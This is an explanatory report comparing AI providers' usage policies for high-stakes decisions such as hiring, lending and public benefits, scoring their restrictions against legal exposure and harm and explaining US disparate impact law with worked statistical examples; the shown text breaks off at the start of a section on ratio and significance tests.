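# Whether AI usage restrictions in high-stakes decisions track legal exposure or actual harm

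## The question and the three things to be measured

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, restrict how customers may use those models to make decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing, insurance, public benefits and similar matters. Most often, they require the customer to have a person check the model's output before acting on it. The companies say these rules protect against harm, while some lawyers and academics see them as protecting the companies from lawsuits. The two explanations are easier to tell apart in areas where harmful decisions do not regularly end in court.

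Suppose an employer uses an AI model to rank job applications, and a Black applicant is not interviewed. If the ranking puts Black applicants at a disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it, the applicant may have a discrimination claim under US law, known as a disparate impact claim, even though nobody intended the result. Now suppose a state agency uses the same model to check who still qualifies for food assistance, and wrongly ends a family's payments because the model misread a payslip. That mistake could have happened to anyone, so discrimination law does not help the family. They can ask the agency to restore the payments, but they may have no claim for the weeks they went without. The family has probably lost more than the applicant, but the agency faces less legal risk than the employer.

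OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are *providers*, which develop general AI models and offer them to others. The employer and the agency are *deployers*, which use AI systems to decide about people. The applicant and the family usually have no dealings with the provider. Provider and deployer are connected by the *usage policy*, the contract terms that set out what a provider's customers may not do with its models, or may do only under certain conditions.

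*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a study of 30 developers, found that developers make their usage policies, which are not laws, binding by writing them into their terms of service or a model's licence. A customer who breaks the rules risks a warning, throttled access, suspension or termination under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, and may lose access under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). These penalties do not get the applicant an interview or the family its money. Both companies tell customers that the rules do not replace the law, and both can agree on different terms with selected customers.

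In this report, a *high-stakes decision* is one that materially affects a person's work, money, home, health, education, legal status or liberty. *Legal exposure* is the practical chance and cost of a lawsuit, fine or enforcement action over a decision. It refers to the deployer's exposure unless the text names the provider. *Harm* is a loss to the person the decision is about, compared with what would have happened if the decision had been made in the realistic alternative way.

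### Three explanations for where the lines fall

The best-developed case for the legal-exposure explanation comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Civil rights law forbids discrimination but leaves unclear what an employer must do to comply. Employers filled the gap with visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. As these spread, managers and later judges came to see them as compliance itself. Organisations thus helped to produce the standard by which courts then judged them, a process Edelman called legal endogeneity. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999), an article on grievance procedures by Edelman and two co-authors, set out the model, and *When organizations rule* (2011), by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, tested it on federal court opinions.

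Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, then examined whether this affected case outcomes, using a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge inferred fair treatment from the existence of a structure without asking whether it worked. The effect was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise leaned towards employees. Many of the structures did not work. Research that Krieger and colleagues review found that diversity training and diversity evaluations did little for women and minorities, whereas hiring and promotion targets that somebody was accountable for raised their numbers in management.

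A rule requiring human review resembles the structures that Edelman described. It costs the provider little, a deployer can document it easily, and a court may find it reassuring even if the reviewer never changes an outcome. But Edelman studied employers, whom the statutes bind directly, and a provider is one step removed. The theory also holds that law and organizations influence each other. If a usage policy and a statute share the same wording, the provider may have copied the legislature, or the legislature may have adopted existing industry practice.

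Some practising lawyers read the policies the same way. When OpenAI revised its rules in October 2025, Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* said that the changes "essentially attempt to limit liability for the output", and noted that they closely matched new state laws on AI in health care. The law firm was inferring this from the text as an outsider, and its comments concern tailored medical and legal advice more than decisions about jobs or loans. Klyman offers broader support, finding that more than 40 of the 127 distinct prohibitions in the 30 policies, as they stood in April 2024, concern content that may be illegal anyway. Some developers also pass the cost of lawsuits to the user. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require users to compensate Meta for any third party's claim arising from their use of the model.

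The providers' stated aims are, on their own, weak evidence that the restrictions track harm. Anthropic says its policy is meant to prevent "real-world harm" and its high-risk requirements are "meant to protect individuals", but a company that cared only about liability would publish the same sentences. The range of decisions covered is stronger evidence. Both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict decisions about public benefits or essential government services, where the person who loses out may have nobody to sue, so a company worried only about lawsuits had little reason to include them. Other details fit either explanation. For example, Anthropic waives human review for certain decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, which makes sense whether the aim is to prevent harm or lawsuits, since few people sue over an approved claim.

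Providers may also have chosen their restrictions for reasons unrelated to legal exposure or harm, such as copying another organisation's list, protecting their reputation or serving their commercial interests (the business explanation). Klyman reports that many developers reuse policies from other organisations, which makes it less likely that anyone weighed each provision. Sixteen of the 30 developers barred customers from using their models to build a competing service. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with militaries easier. Klyman also notes that 26 policies explicitly prohibited misinformation and only 21 explicitly prohibited child sexual abuse material, and suggests that some developers respond more to political embarrassment than to harm or liability. This comparison is weakened by the fact that all 30 policies also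 had a general ban on illegal content, which covers abuse material.

High similarity between two short policies is weak evidence of copying. Klyman measured similarity as the share of the 127 categories on which two policies agree, and counted a category that both leave out as agreement. Two developers with ten prohibitions each would agree on at least 107 categories, or 84%, even if they had no prohibitions in common. Anthropic, which had the longest list at 69 prohibitions, agreed with Meta, Amazon, Mistral and several others on less than 60% of categories. Copying therefore does not explain Anthropic's policy as a whole well, at least in 2024, though a provider can still borrow one passage, such as a list of sensitive areas from a statute.

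The explanations part company in the situations below.

| Explanation | High harm, low exposure | Low harm, high exposure | A change in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | Weak rule or none | Strict rule | Providers tighten or loosen their rules soon afterwards, in the same direction |
| Harm | Strict rule | Weak rule or none | No change, unless the law alters how often or how badly people get hurt |
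| Business | Depends on copied lists, publicity and valuable customers | Depends on the same things | New wording if providers copy the statute; otherwise no change |

Domains where harm and legal exposure are both high don't show which one restrictions track, since both predict a strict rule. A change in the law is informative mainly when the law gets weaker. Legislatures often pass new rules after a scandal, which also brings new evidence of harm and bad publicity, so every explanation predicts that providers will tighten their restrictions. A repeal lowers exposure without changing the harm. Even then, a provider with a single worldwide policy may keep a rule because another jurisdiction still requires it.

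### Measuring harm

A measure of harm should start with the share of people whom the system wrongly refuses, removes or marks down. Overall accuracy is the wrong figure because it also counts errors that don't hurt the person affected, such as an agency paying somebody too much. Averages can also hide a gap between groups. If a tool wrongly refuses 1% of applicants in a group that makes up three quarters of the total, and 5% of the rest, the average is 2%. The gap matters for discrimination law, but a measure of harm has to include the error rates as well, because a tool that wrongly refuses 10% of every group hurts many people without any gap.

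Severity differs enormously from one error to another. Missing one interview among many is a smaller loss than missing a month's food money, and much depends on whether anyone can reverse the decision and how quickly. In rough terms:

total harm = number of decisions × rate of harmful errors × average loss per error

A hypothetical example shows why the error rate alone can mislead. An agency's caseworkers can re-examine 20,000 benefit cases a year, and they wrongly end payments in 5% of them, or 1,000 cases. The agency then buys a tool that wrongly ends payments in only 2% of cases. Because each check is now cheap, the agency re-examines 200,000 cases a year and wrongly ends payments in 4,000.

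| Way of deciding | Cases a year | Wrongful terminations | People wrongly cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, as before | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| The tool | 200,000 | 2% | 4,000 |
| Caseworkers, if they examined every case | 200,000 | 5% | 10,000 |

The tool is more accurate but wrongly cuts off four times as many people. Whether it does harm on balance depends on the alternative. If the agency would otherwise have kept examining 20,000 cases, the tool adds 3,000 wrongful terminations a year. If the agency would have hired enough staff to examine all 200,000, the tool prevents 6,000. For most agencies the smaller caseload is the realistic alternative, and comparing only error rates would miss the increase. Slower correction can widen the difference. If caseworkers' mistakes last two weeks on average and the tool's last ten, the total time families go without payments rises from 2,000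 weeks to 40,000.

The human baseline also matters when an AI tool produces a bad result. Employers discriminated and loan officers made mistakes before they used software, so a bad result is evidence of harm in the sense used here only if the people or the older system the tool replaced would have done better.

### Why incident records are a poor measure

Two large public collections record AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors maintain, held 1,460 incidents in 2026, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which sorts news articles automatically, held 9,218. These totals cannot simply stand in for harm when comparing domains. As Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a raw count mixes how widely people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and how likely somebody is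 to report the harm.

Differences in reporting rates can distort incident counts. Suppose hiring and benefits each produce 1,000 wrongful decisions of equal severity. If lawyers and journalists publicize 5% of the hiring cases, but only 0.5% of the benefits cases become public, a database would hold 50 hiring incidents and five benefits incidents, and hiring would look ten times as harmful. If legal exposure helps make cases public, the count partly measures exposure. A researcher who used it to measure harm could then find that restrictions track harm when they actually track legal exposure.

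Mengesha and colleagues describe a harm's route into a database as a funnel. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise AI as the cause, a record has to survive, the record has to reach a person willing to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. Losses at these stages multiply. Sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English-speaking victim in a regulated sector has a good chance of getting through. Their example of harm that does not get through is a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language. The model penalises residents of certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, and nobody ever names the pattern.

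Losses that build up over time rarely appear in the two databases behind *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), because both define an incident as a single event. Which incidents get recorded also depends partly on their legal visibility. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that its method "favors acute, legally visible, and socially alarming events". Counting lawsuits directly doesn't solve this problem, because filing rates depend on how the legal market responds to AI as much as on the underlying harm, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cautions. The records are also shaped by who collects them. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Reliance on news coverage overrepresents large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose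 Risks Count?* (2026).

Liability can also lower the count. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies know the most about their own failures but are the most reluctant to write them down, because a plaintiff's lawyer could obtain the record. A high risk of lawsuits therefore exposes some cases and leaves others unrecorded. Nobody knows which effect is larger, or whether the balance is the same in lending as in health care, so there is no simple way to correct the count.

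The number of database entries also does not measure the number of people affected. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found 12 matching entries for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. They propose estimating use and harm separately and following trends, because a constant bias largely cancels out when comparing one year with the next. It does not cancel out when comparing hiring with benefits in the same year. Incident records are still good evidence that a kind of harm has occurred and of how people reacted to it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) draws lessons from how companies and the public responded to 962 incidents. Audits that test a tool on known cases and official reviews of an agency's whole caseload are better evidence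 for comparing domains, because the investigator chooses which decisions to examine.

### Three scores

A score from 0 to 3 for each quantity makes it possible to set domains side by side.

| Score | Restriction | Legal exposure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rule | No workable claim | No good evidence |
| 1 | Human review | Notice or procedural duties only | Errors or disparities shown in tests |
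| 2 | Qualified human review, plus disclosure to the person | A claim that faces serious barriers | Documented harm to real people |
| 3 | A ban, or use only with the provider's approval | Claims that regularly end in payment or court orders | Severe harm documented on a large scale |

*Human review* means that a person checks the model's output and can change it before it takes effect. OpenAI's general requirement of human review for high-stakes actions scores 1, Anthropic's requirement of a qualified reviewer and disclosure scores 2, and Anthropic's prohibition on criminal justice decisions scores 3.

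The restriction score grades a rule's wording and not its enforcement, about which developers publish little. At the time of Klyman's study, Google had disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. The steps on each scale are not equal, so the order of the domains is informative but averages mean little. If restrictions follow legal exposure, domains with higher exposure should have stricter rules than other domains with the same harm score. If restrictions follow harm, domains with higher harm scores should have stricter rules than other domains with the same exposure.

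The harm score needs the most caution because it grades the evidence of harm, so a 0 can mean either that a practice is safe or that nobody has studied it. That evidence comes partly from lawsuits, which force deployers to hand over documents that researchers could not otherwise obtain. Domains where nobody can sue will therefore tend to have less evidence, and their harm scores are more likely to be too low than too high.

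## How to read a usage policy: which decisions are restricted and how strictly

Providers publish their usage policies, so anyone can work out a restriction score by reading them, but small differences in wording change what a customer has to do. Suppose a bank has a model sort loan applications into approvals and refusals, and each evening a loan officer signs the whole list without opening a file. The bank would break Anthropic's rules but might satisfy OpenAI's or Google's. If it ran certain freely downloadable models on its own computers, probably no provider's rule would prohibit this.

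### Which decisions the rules cover

Anthropic's current rules, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, are the most detailed. They cover only the uses they name, in eleven areas: legal advice, medical care, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to health care, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. Anthropic lists specific acts under each area. Employment includes screening and ranking candidates and setting a worker's shifts, hours or pay. Housing includes ranking rental applications and starting an eviction. In 2025 Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing uses, but they now apply to anyone who uses its models for these purposes.

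Anthropic's requirements cover recommendations, so they apply when a model ranks ten candidates, even if a manager makes the final choice. They exclude internal summaries and analysis that stop short of a recommendation. A recruiter can therefore ask for a half-page summary of each CV without having to meet the requirements. The candidates are not much safer than if the model had ranked them, because a summary can leave out experience that would have earned someone an interview.

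OpenAI's current policy, which took effect on 20 November 2026, bars the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The previous version, which survives in a printed copy, said "decisions" instead of "actions". The new word also covers transactions, submissions and other steps, so the rule applies to an AI agent that files an eviction notice on a landlord's behalf. OpenAI names twelve areas, including employment, credit, housing, essential government services and migration, but introduces them with "such as", so the rule can also apply in areas it doesn't name. The test is whether the step materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests.

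Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is narrower. It concerns automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" in high-risk domains, and gives seven examples of such domains. Education, immigration and policing are not among them, although the policy could cover all three because it introduces its list with "for example". Google may also make exceptions where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm.

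Microsoft and Amazon define restricted decisions mainly by their effects. Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* (April 2025 version) covers applications that may have a consequential impact on somebody's legal or financial position, life or job opportunities, or human rights, or that may cause physical or psychological harm. The *Responsible AI Policy* (2025) of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, covers decisions that affect fundamental rights, health or safety, such as those about government benefits and lending. AWS also applies its policy to other companies' models on its platform, and Anthropic applies its own policy to customers who use its model Claude through a cloud company. An employer using Claude through AWS therefore has to satisfy both.

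SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok models, has the wording that appears strictest. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids "high-stakes automated decisions" about credit, jobs, housing and other important matters, with no exception for decisions that a person reviews. But a decision that a person has properly checked is arguably not automated, and the company's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) tell users to apply human review before using the model's output. The policy also lists these decisions among ways of failing to comply with the law, so a customer could argue that it bans only unlawful ones.

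Providers name much the same areas in their policies. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' terms from November 2025 and found high-stakes requirements at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI but not at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Providers differ more in what triggers the rule and what the customer must then do.

| Provider | What the rule covers | Areas | Required check | Must the customer tell the person? |
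|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recommendations | Closed list of eleven | Meaningful review by a qualified person | Yes |
| OpenAI | Actions, including decisions | Open list of twelve | Human review | No |
| Google | Decisions that damage a person's rights | Open list of seven | Human supervision | No |
| Microsoft | Decisions and actions with a consequential impact | Defined by effect | Appropriate human oversight | Yes, if users might think a human decided |
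| AWS | Consequential decisions | Defined by effect, with examples | Risk evaluation, appropriate human oversight and testing | No |
| SpaceXSI | Automated decisions | Open list of seven | None stated | Only a general duty to be open about using AI |

### Who checks the output

Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one for the activity. The reviewer must "meaningfully" review the recommendation before anyone acts on it and have the authority to change it. A loan officer who signs a list of recommendations each evening without reading them has that authority but does not meet the review requirement.

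OpenAI's high-stakes clause requires "human review" without defining the reviewer or the review, so the bank could at least argue that a signature is enough. OpenAI has a more demanding standard for government customers in national security and law enforcement. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, the company acknowledges that reviewers may defer to a model or lack the time to assess its output, and promises to consider whether a system "enables real and appropriate human judgment". It has not added this standard to the general rule for employers and lenders.

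"Supervision" and "oversight" may require even less. A lender that audits a sample of last month's refusals is supervising its system in some sense, though nobody checked the refusals before they went out. Google, Microsoft and AWS do not clearly rule out this approach.

The duty to tell the affected person about the AI is also limited. Anthropic's customers must say that they used AI, but need not name the model, give reasons or offer an appeal. Microsoft wants disclosure that prevents "users" from mistaking an AI decision for a human one, but it is unclear whether a rejected applicant, who may never use the software, counts as a user.

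In criminal justice, Anthropic prohibits customers from using its models to make or suggest decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute, sentence or release anyone, even with human review. Police and courts may use the models for legal research. OpenAI permits law enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved. Its principles exclude uses such as automated findings that someone meets the legal standard for arrest or detention. Microsoft bans particular tools, such as facial recognition by or for state and local police in the United States, and applies its general oversight rule to other police decisions.

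Some bans apply to a particular method in all these areas. OpenAI prohibits customers from using its services to evaluate or classify people based on their social behaviour or personal traits. Read literally, this would forbid a hiring tool that scores applicants' personalities, even if a recruiter reviewed every score. The ban's intended scope is unclear, since most judgments about job applicants concern personal traits of some kind.

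### Two exceptions in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic waives prior human review for four kinds of decision: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a health care service or programme, and granting or continuing a public benefit. The waiver applies only where the law permits it and the result is wholly favourable to the person, so a partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify.

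If an agency uses Claude to process 1,000 benefit renewals, the model might recommend continuing 900, reducing 40 and ending 60. The agency can continue the 900 at once, but a qualified person must review the other 100. At 15 minutes a case, this takes 25 hours of staff time instead of 250. The agency could save the other 225 hours or use them to look more closely at the cases where a family could lose money. The main risk to recipients is that the agency overpays them by mistake and later demands the money back.

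The four do not include loans, tenancies, jobs or university places, and Anthropic's policy does not explain why. One plausible reason is that approval in these areas is not always good for everyone concerned. A borrower may be unable to repay, and a candidate who moves up a ranking pushes somebody else down. The same exception is broader in Google's rule, which covers only detrimental decisions, so a bank may approve loans automatically. OpenAI has no such exception. Paying a large insurance claim materially affects the claimant, so OpenAI's wording seems to require review even when the decision is in the claimant's favor.

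The waiver also suits Anthropic's business. Davidson and colleagues point out that in January 2026 the company announced Claude for Healthcare and promoted it for uses including prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. Under the waiver, insurers can automate approvals, which do not harm patients, and need reviewers only for other decisions. So the waiver fits the business explanation as well as the other two.

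Under the other exception, Anthropic's requirements do not apply when a customer uses a model to carry out a decision that a person has already made, or to apply a fixed formula that calls for "no judgment about the individual". Suppose families qualify for food assistance if they earn less than $2,000 a month. If a caseworker enters a family's income and the model only compares it with the limit, the exception applies. But if the model has to determine whether a one-off overtime payment counts as regular income, that takes judgment, so a qualified person must review the result.

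The misread payslip from the start of this report falls between the two. The model copies $2,150 where the payslip shows $1,250, and a fixed rule then ends the family's payments. The agency could argue that copying a number involves no judgment about anyone. Anthropic could reply that reading the evidence is part of determining eligibility, which is on its list. The wording does not settle which is right, although such errors are easy to make and expensive for the family.

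If an agency adopts a faulty formula, the exception for fixed rules lets a model apply it to everybody without review. This makes sense if Anthropic is concerned only with what its model adds, since a spreadsheet would produce the same result. But the model can still do harm by making it practical to apply the formula to far more people. The exception also fits the deployer's legal exposure poorly. A rigid hiring cut-off can lead to a disparate impact claim even if the software only applies the cut-off, so a company that based its policy on its customers' risk of being sued would have reason to keep the review requirement here.

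### Models that anyone can download

The rules above are easiest to apply when customers reach a model through a company's servers. But some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it privately. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models of this kind on the sharing site Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) referred to a usage policy in their documentation, and 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow almost any use. These figures count models, so they do not show how many landlords or employers use such models to make decisions about people.

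The Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which made up 19.2% of the sample, show how a published restriction can bind no one. *Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026) quotes Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen as telling users not to make "automated decisions in domains that affect an individual's rights". But Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and does not mention the policy in the licence or the documentation. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad grant of rights leaves no room for extra limits on use. If they are right, a landlord who downloads one of these models and lets it reject tenants breaks no enforceable rule of Alibaba's, though housing law still applies.

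Meta is firmer and makes its usage policy part of the Llama licence. But the clause that Arshid and colleagues cite from Llama 2 and 3.2 forbids the unlicensed practice of professions such as law and medicine, so it doesn't cover a landlord rejecting a tenant, which requires no professional licence. Mistral's late 2025 usage policy similarly barred customers from giving legal, medical or financial advice without proper qualification. Mistral has since issued a version dated June 2026, according to ConductAtlas. DeepSeek attaches use restrictions to its main models, but releases its distilled models, smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one, under the MIT licence together with the terms of the models they build on.

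Even a restriction inside a licence may be hard to enforce. Chae and colleagues note that these licences rest on copyright, that courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, and that US courts are often unwilling to enforce terms that a user could reach only through a hyperlink. The developer also cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines. Klyman still expects most businesses to comply because they want to avoid legal risk.

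### What providers disclose about enforcement

Klyman's 2024 study also shows why the length of a policy is a poor guide to its strictness. Developers that released their models' weights had an average of 24.5 prohibitions, compared with 20 for developers that kept them private. One explanation Klyman offers is that a prohibition is less of a burden on a developer that cannot enforce it against individual users.

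At that time, developers disclosed little about enforcement. In an earlier version of the analysis, Klyman reported that 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies and 2 gave users any justification when they enforced them. The full study cited a later count of 14 developers, in which 10 disclosed some general details about enforcement, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether they gave reasons. The two counts cover different numbers of companies, so the increase is not clear evidence of progress.

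Providers now describe their enforcement procedures more fully. Google says it looks for misuse with automated systems and human reviewers, notifies users of confirmed violations, may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders and hears appeals. Its examples of misuse include fraud, attacks on its safety filters and sexual images made without consent, but not automated decisions. OpenAI and SpaceXSI also offer appeals, and Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* allow for automated monitoring. None of these companies' policies includes figures on customers that lost access for skipping human review.

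Providers have difficulty detecting when a customer skips a required human review. If an employer asks a model to rank 50 applicants, the provider may see the request and the ranking, but not whether a recruiter read the ranking before the rejections went out. Requests for malware are easier to detect because the violation appears in the conversation itself. AWS partly addresses this problem by requiring customers to describe their intended uses and their compliance if asked, though a customer could answer inaccurately.

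The best evidence on compliance comes from Arshid and colleagues, who read the code of 173 open-source projects in fields such as health care, finance and autonomous driving. In 45 of them, a model's output drove decisions, and 36 of those had no human step in the code. The researchers judged that 25 of the 45 potentially broke the terms of a model they used, including 14 that used OpenAI's GPT models. These results show that programmers often build systems without the required check. The study is much weaker evidence about employers and lenders, because none of the 45 projects came from its hiring or banking categories. A business could also add human review outside the software. Some of the terms counted, such as Google's advice not to rely on Gemini for medical or legal guidance, read more like warnings than prohibitions.

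### Restriction scores by domain

The table below uses the restriction scale from the previous section, where 1 means human review, 2 means qualified review plus disclosure, and 3 means a ban or a requirement to get the provider's approval. Quoted words come from the clause that covers the domain, and "general" means that the provider's broader wording appears to include the domain without naming it.

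Google, Microsoft and AWS score 1, although supervision or oversight may not require checking every output. Microsoft's disclosure duty does not raise its score to 2, because the duty does not require a qualified reviewer. SpaceXSI scores 1 on the assumption that "automated" means unreviewed. If its ban also covered decisions a person had checked, it would score 3 in every row. Meta and Mistral are absent because their clauses described above concern professional advice and would score 0 for decisions.

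Scores differ more between providers than between domains. Each provider gives hiring, lending and public benefits the same score, and only policing and criminal justice ever score higher. None of these providers requires stricter review for hiring than for benefits, as it might if it graded its rules by the risk of a lawsuit, and none grades its rules by the severity of the loss.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | AWS | SpaceXSI |
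|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2: area 7 | 1: "employment" | 1: "employment" | 1: "employment opportunities" | 1: "hire or terminate employees" | 1: "employment" |
| Credit | 2: area 4 | 1: "financial activities and credit" | 1: "finance" | 1: "financial position" | 1: "lending/credit" | 1: "financial credit" |
| Housing | 2: area 6 | 1: "housing" | 1: "housing" | 1: general | 1: "housing" | 1: "housing" |
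| Insurance | 2: area 5 | 1: "insurance" | 1: "insurance" | 1: general | 1: general | 1: "insurance" |
| Health care | 2: areas 2 and 9 | 1: "medical" | 1: "healthcare" | 1: "physical or psychological harm" | 1: "medical diagnosis" | 1: "medical" |
| Public benefits | 2: area 10 | 1: "essential government services" | 1: "social welfare" | 1: "financial position" | 1: "government benefits" | 1: general |
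| Education | 2: area 8 | 1: "education" | 1: general | 1: "life opportunities" | 1: "education" | 1: "educational" |
| Immigration | 2: area 11 | 1: "migration" | 1: general | 1: "legal position" | 1: general | 1: general |
| Civil courts | 2: area 11 | 1: "legal" | 1: "legal" | 1: "legal position" | 1: "judicial proceedings" | 1: "legal" |
| Criminal courts | 3: ban on criminal justice decisions | 1: "legal" (3 if the use counts as law enforcement) | 1: "legal" | 1: "legal position" | 1: "judicial proceedings" | 1: "legal" |
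| Policing | 3: ban on law enforcement decisions | 3: "review and approval" | 1: general | 1: general (3 for facial recognition by US state and local police) | 1: general | 1: general |

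## How a disparate impact claim works

Each provider's rules treat hiring and public benefits alike, but US discrimination law treats them differently. The rejected job applicant from the start of this report could bring a disparate impact claim without proving that the employer intended to discriminate. The scope of such a claim depends on whether the decision concerns a job, a home or a public service.

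### Where the doctrine comes from

The claim dates from the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a power station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where every job paid less than any job in the other departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against job discrimination, took effect in July 1965. That same day, the company began requiring new hires to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests for any job outside the Labor Department.

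These requirements excluded far more Black people than white people. In 1960, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included Duke Power's two. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, holding that if a neutral requirement screens out Black applicants, the employer has to show that it relates to the job. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements did, and white employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the same work well without one.

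Parts of the ruling apply easily to AI. The Court endorsed guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, under which a test is not justified just because a self-described expert prepared it. So a vendor's assurance that its model finds good candidates probably does not justify using it. The Court also held that tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". A model trained on a company's past hiring may measure neither, because it learns whom managers used to choose.

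### The three steps

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made these cases harder to win. An employer now had only to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the plaintiff had to disprove it. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991 chiefly in response, according to Epstein, in *Antidiscrimination Legislation (Update 2a)*. The Act wrote the doctrine into Title VII and put the burden of proof back on the employer. A case now goes through three steps, which HR-Guide's *EEO*, a reference page for personnel managers, sets out with the statute's wording:

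1. The plaintiff proves that a particular practice has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group, usually with statistics.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's needs with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

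An applicant therefore needs to show more than a mostly white workforce. But a model's ranking is an identifiable practice, and the 1991 Act lets a plaintiff challenge a process as a whole if its parts cannot be separated, which helps plaintiffs when a model combines hundreds of inputs.

The *Civil Rights Act of 1991* also limits what a plaintiff can win. It allows compensation for distress and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, but expressly excludes disparate impact claims from both. A plaintiff who wins a disparate impact claim can generally get back pay and an order to change the practice. One rejected applicant's back pay may be too little to justify a lawyer's time, but back pay for thousands of applicants can be expensive.

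### A hiring example

Suppose 400 white candidates and 200 Black candidates apply to an employer, which uses a model to choose whom to interview. The model selects 200 of the white candidates (50%) and 70 of the Black candidates (35%).

The quickest check is to divide the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 0.70. Under guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. This *four-fifths rule* is a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies and does not define discrimination. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines in late 2026.

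A significance test instead measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. DCI Consulting (2010) lists two common methods, Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, and the two-standard-deviation test. The latter divides the gap by the amount of variation to expect if the model favoured neither group. Since the model picked 45% of all candidates:

standard deviations = (0.50 − 0.35) ÷ √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/400 + 1/200)) = 0.15 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 3.5

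A gap of more than about two standard deviations usually counts as statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a gap of 3.5 or more about one time in 2,000, so the applicant has good evidence of a disparity.

The employer now has to justify the model. Suppose 189 of the 270 people interviewed (70%) passed a realistic test of the work, compared with 50% when recruiters chose the candidates, and the court accepts this as proof of business necessity. The applicant then needs an alternative. An expert retrains the model without unbroken employment history as an input. The new version picks 188 white candidates (47%) and 82 Black candidates (41%), and 186 of the 270 (69%) pass the test.

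With the second model, 12 more Black candidates get an interview and three fewer interviewees pass. The ratio rises to 0.87, and the gap falls to 1.4 standard deviations. Title VII does not specify how much accuracy an employer must give up, so a court would have to decide whether losing three good candidates out of 189 matters. If the court decided that it did not, and the employer still refused to switch models, the applicant would win.

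Employers and their vendors can search for a less discriminatory alternative more easily than they used to, because a software developer can train 50 versions of a model and compare them. Duke Power could not easily have tested that many alternatives to its diploma requirement. A rejected applicant usually needs a court order for access to the model and its data before starting such a search.

Human review, the main requirement in providers' usage policies, addresses none of these points. If a recruiter approves the model's whole list, the selection rates stay at 50% and 35%. If the recruiter changes the list, the plaintiff can challenge the final rates, because disparate impact claims also cover subjective procedures such as interviews. A policy designed to reduce this legal risk would tell customers to compare selection rates and try alternatives. Of the six providers compared in the previous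 section, only AWS requires any testing. Review might still help an employer in practice, since Krieger and colleagues found that judges often infer fair treatment just because a procedure exists.

### When the ratio and the test disagree

The ratio ignores the number of applicants, while the significance test depends heavily on it.

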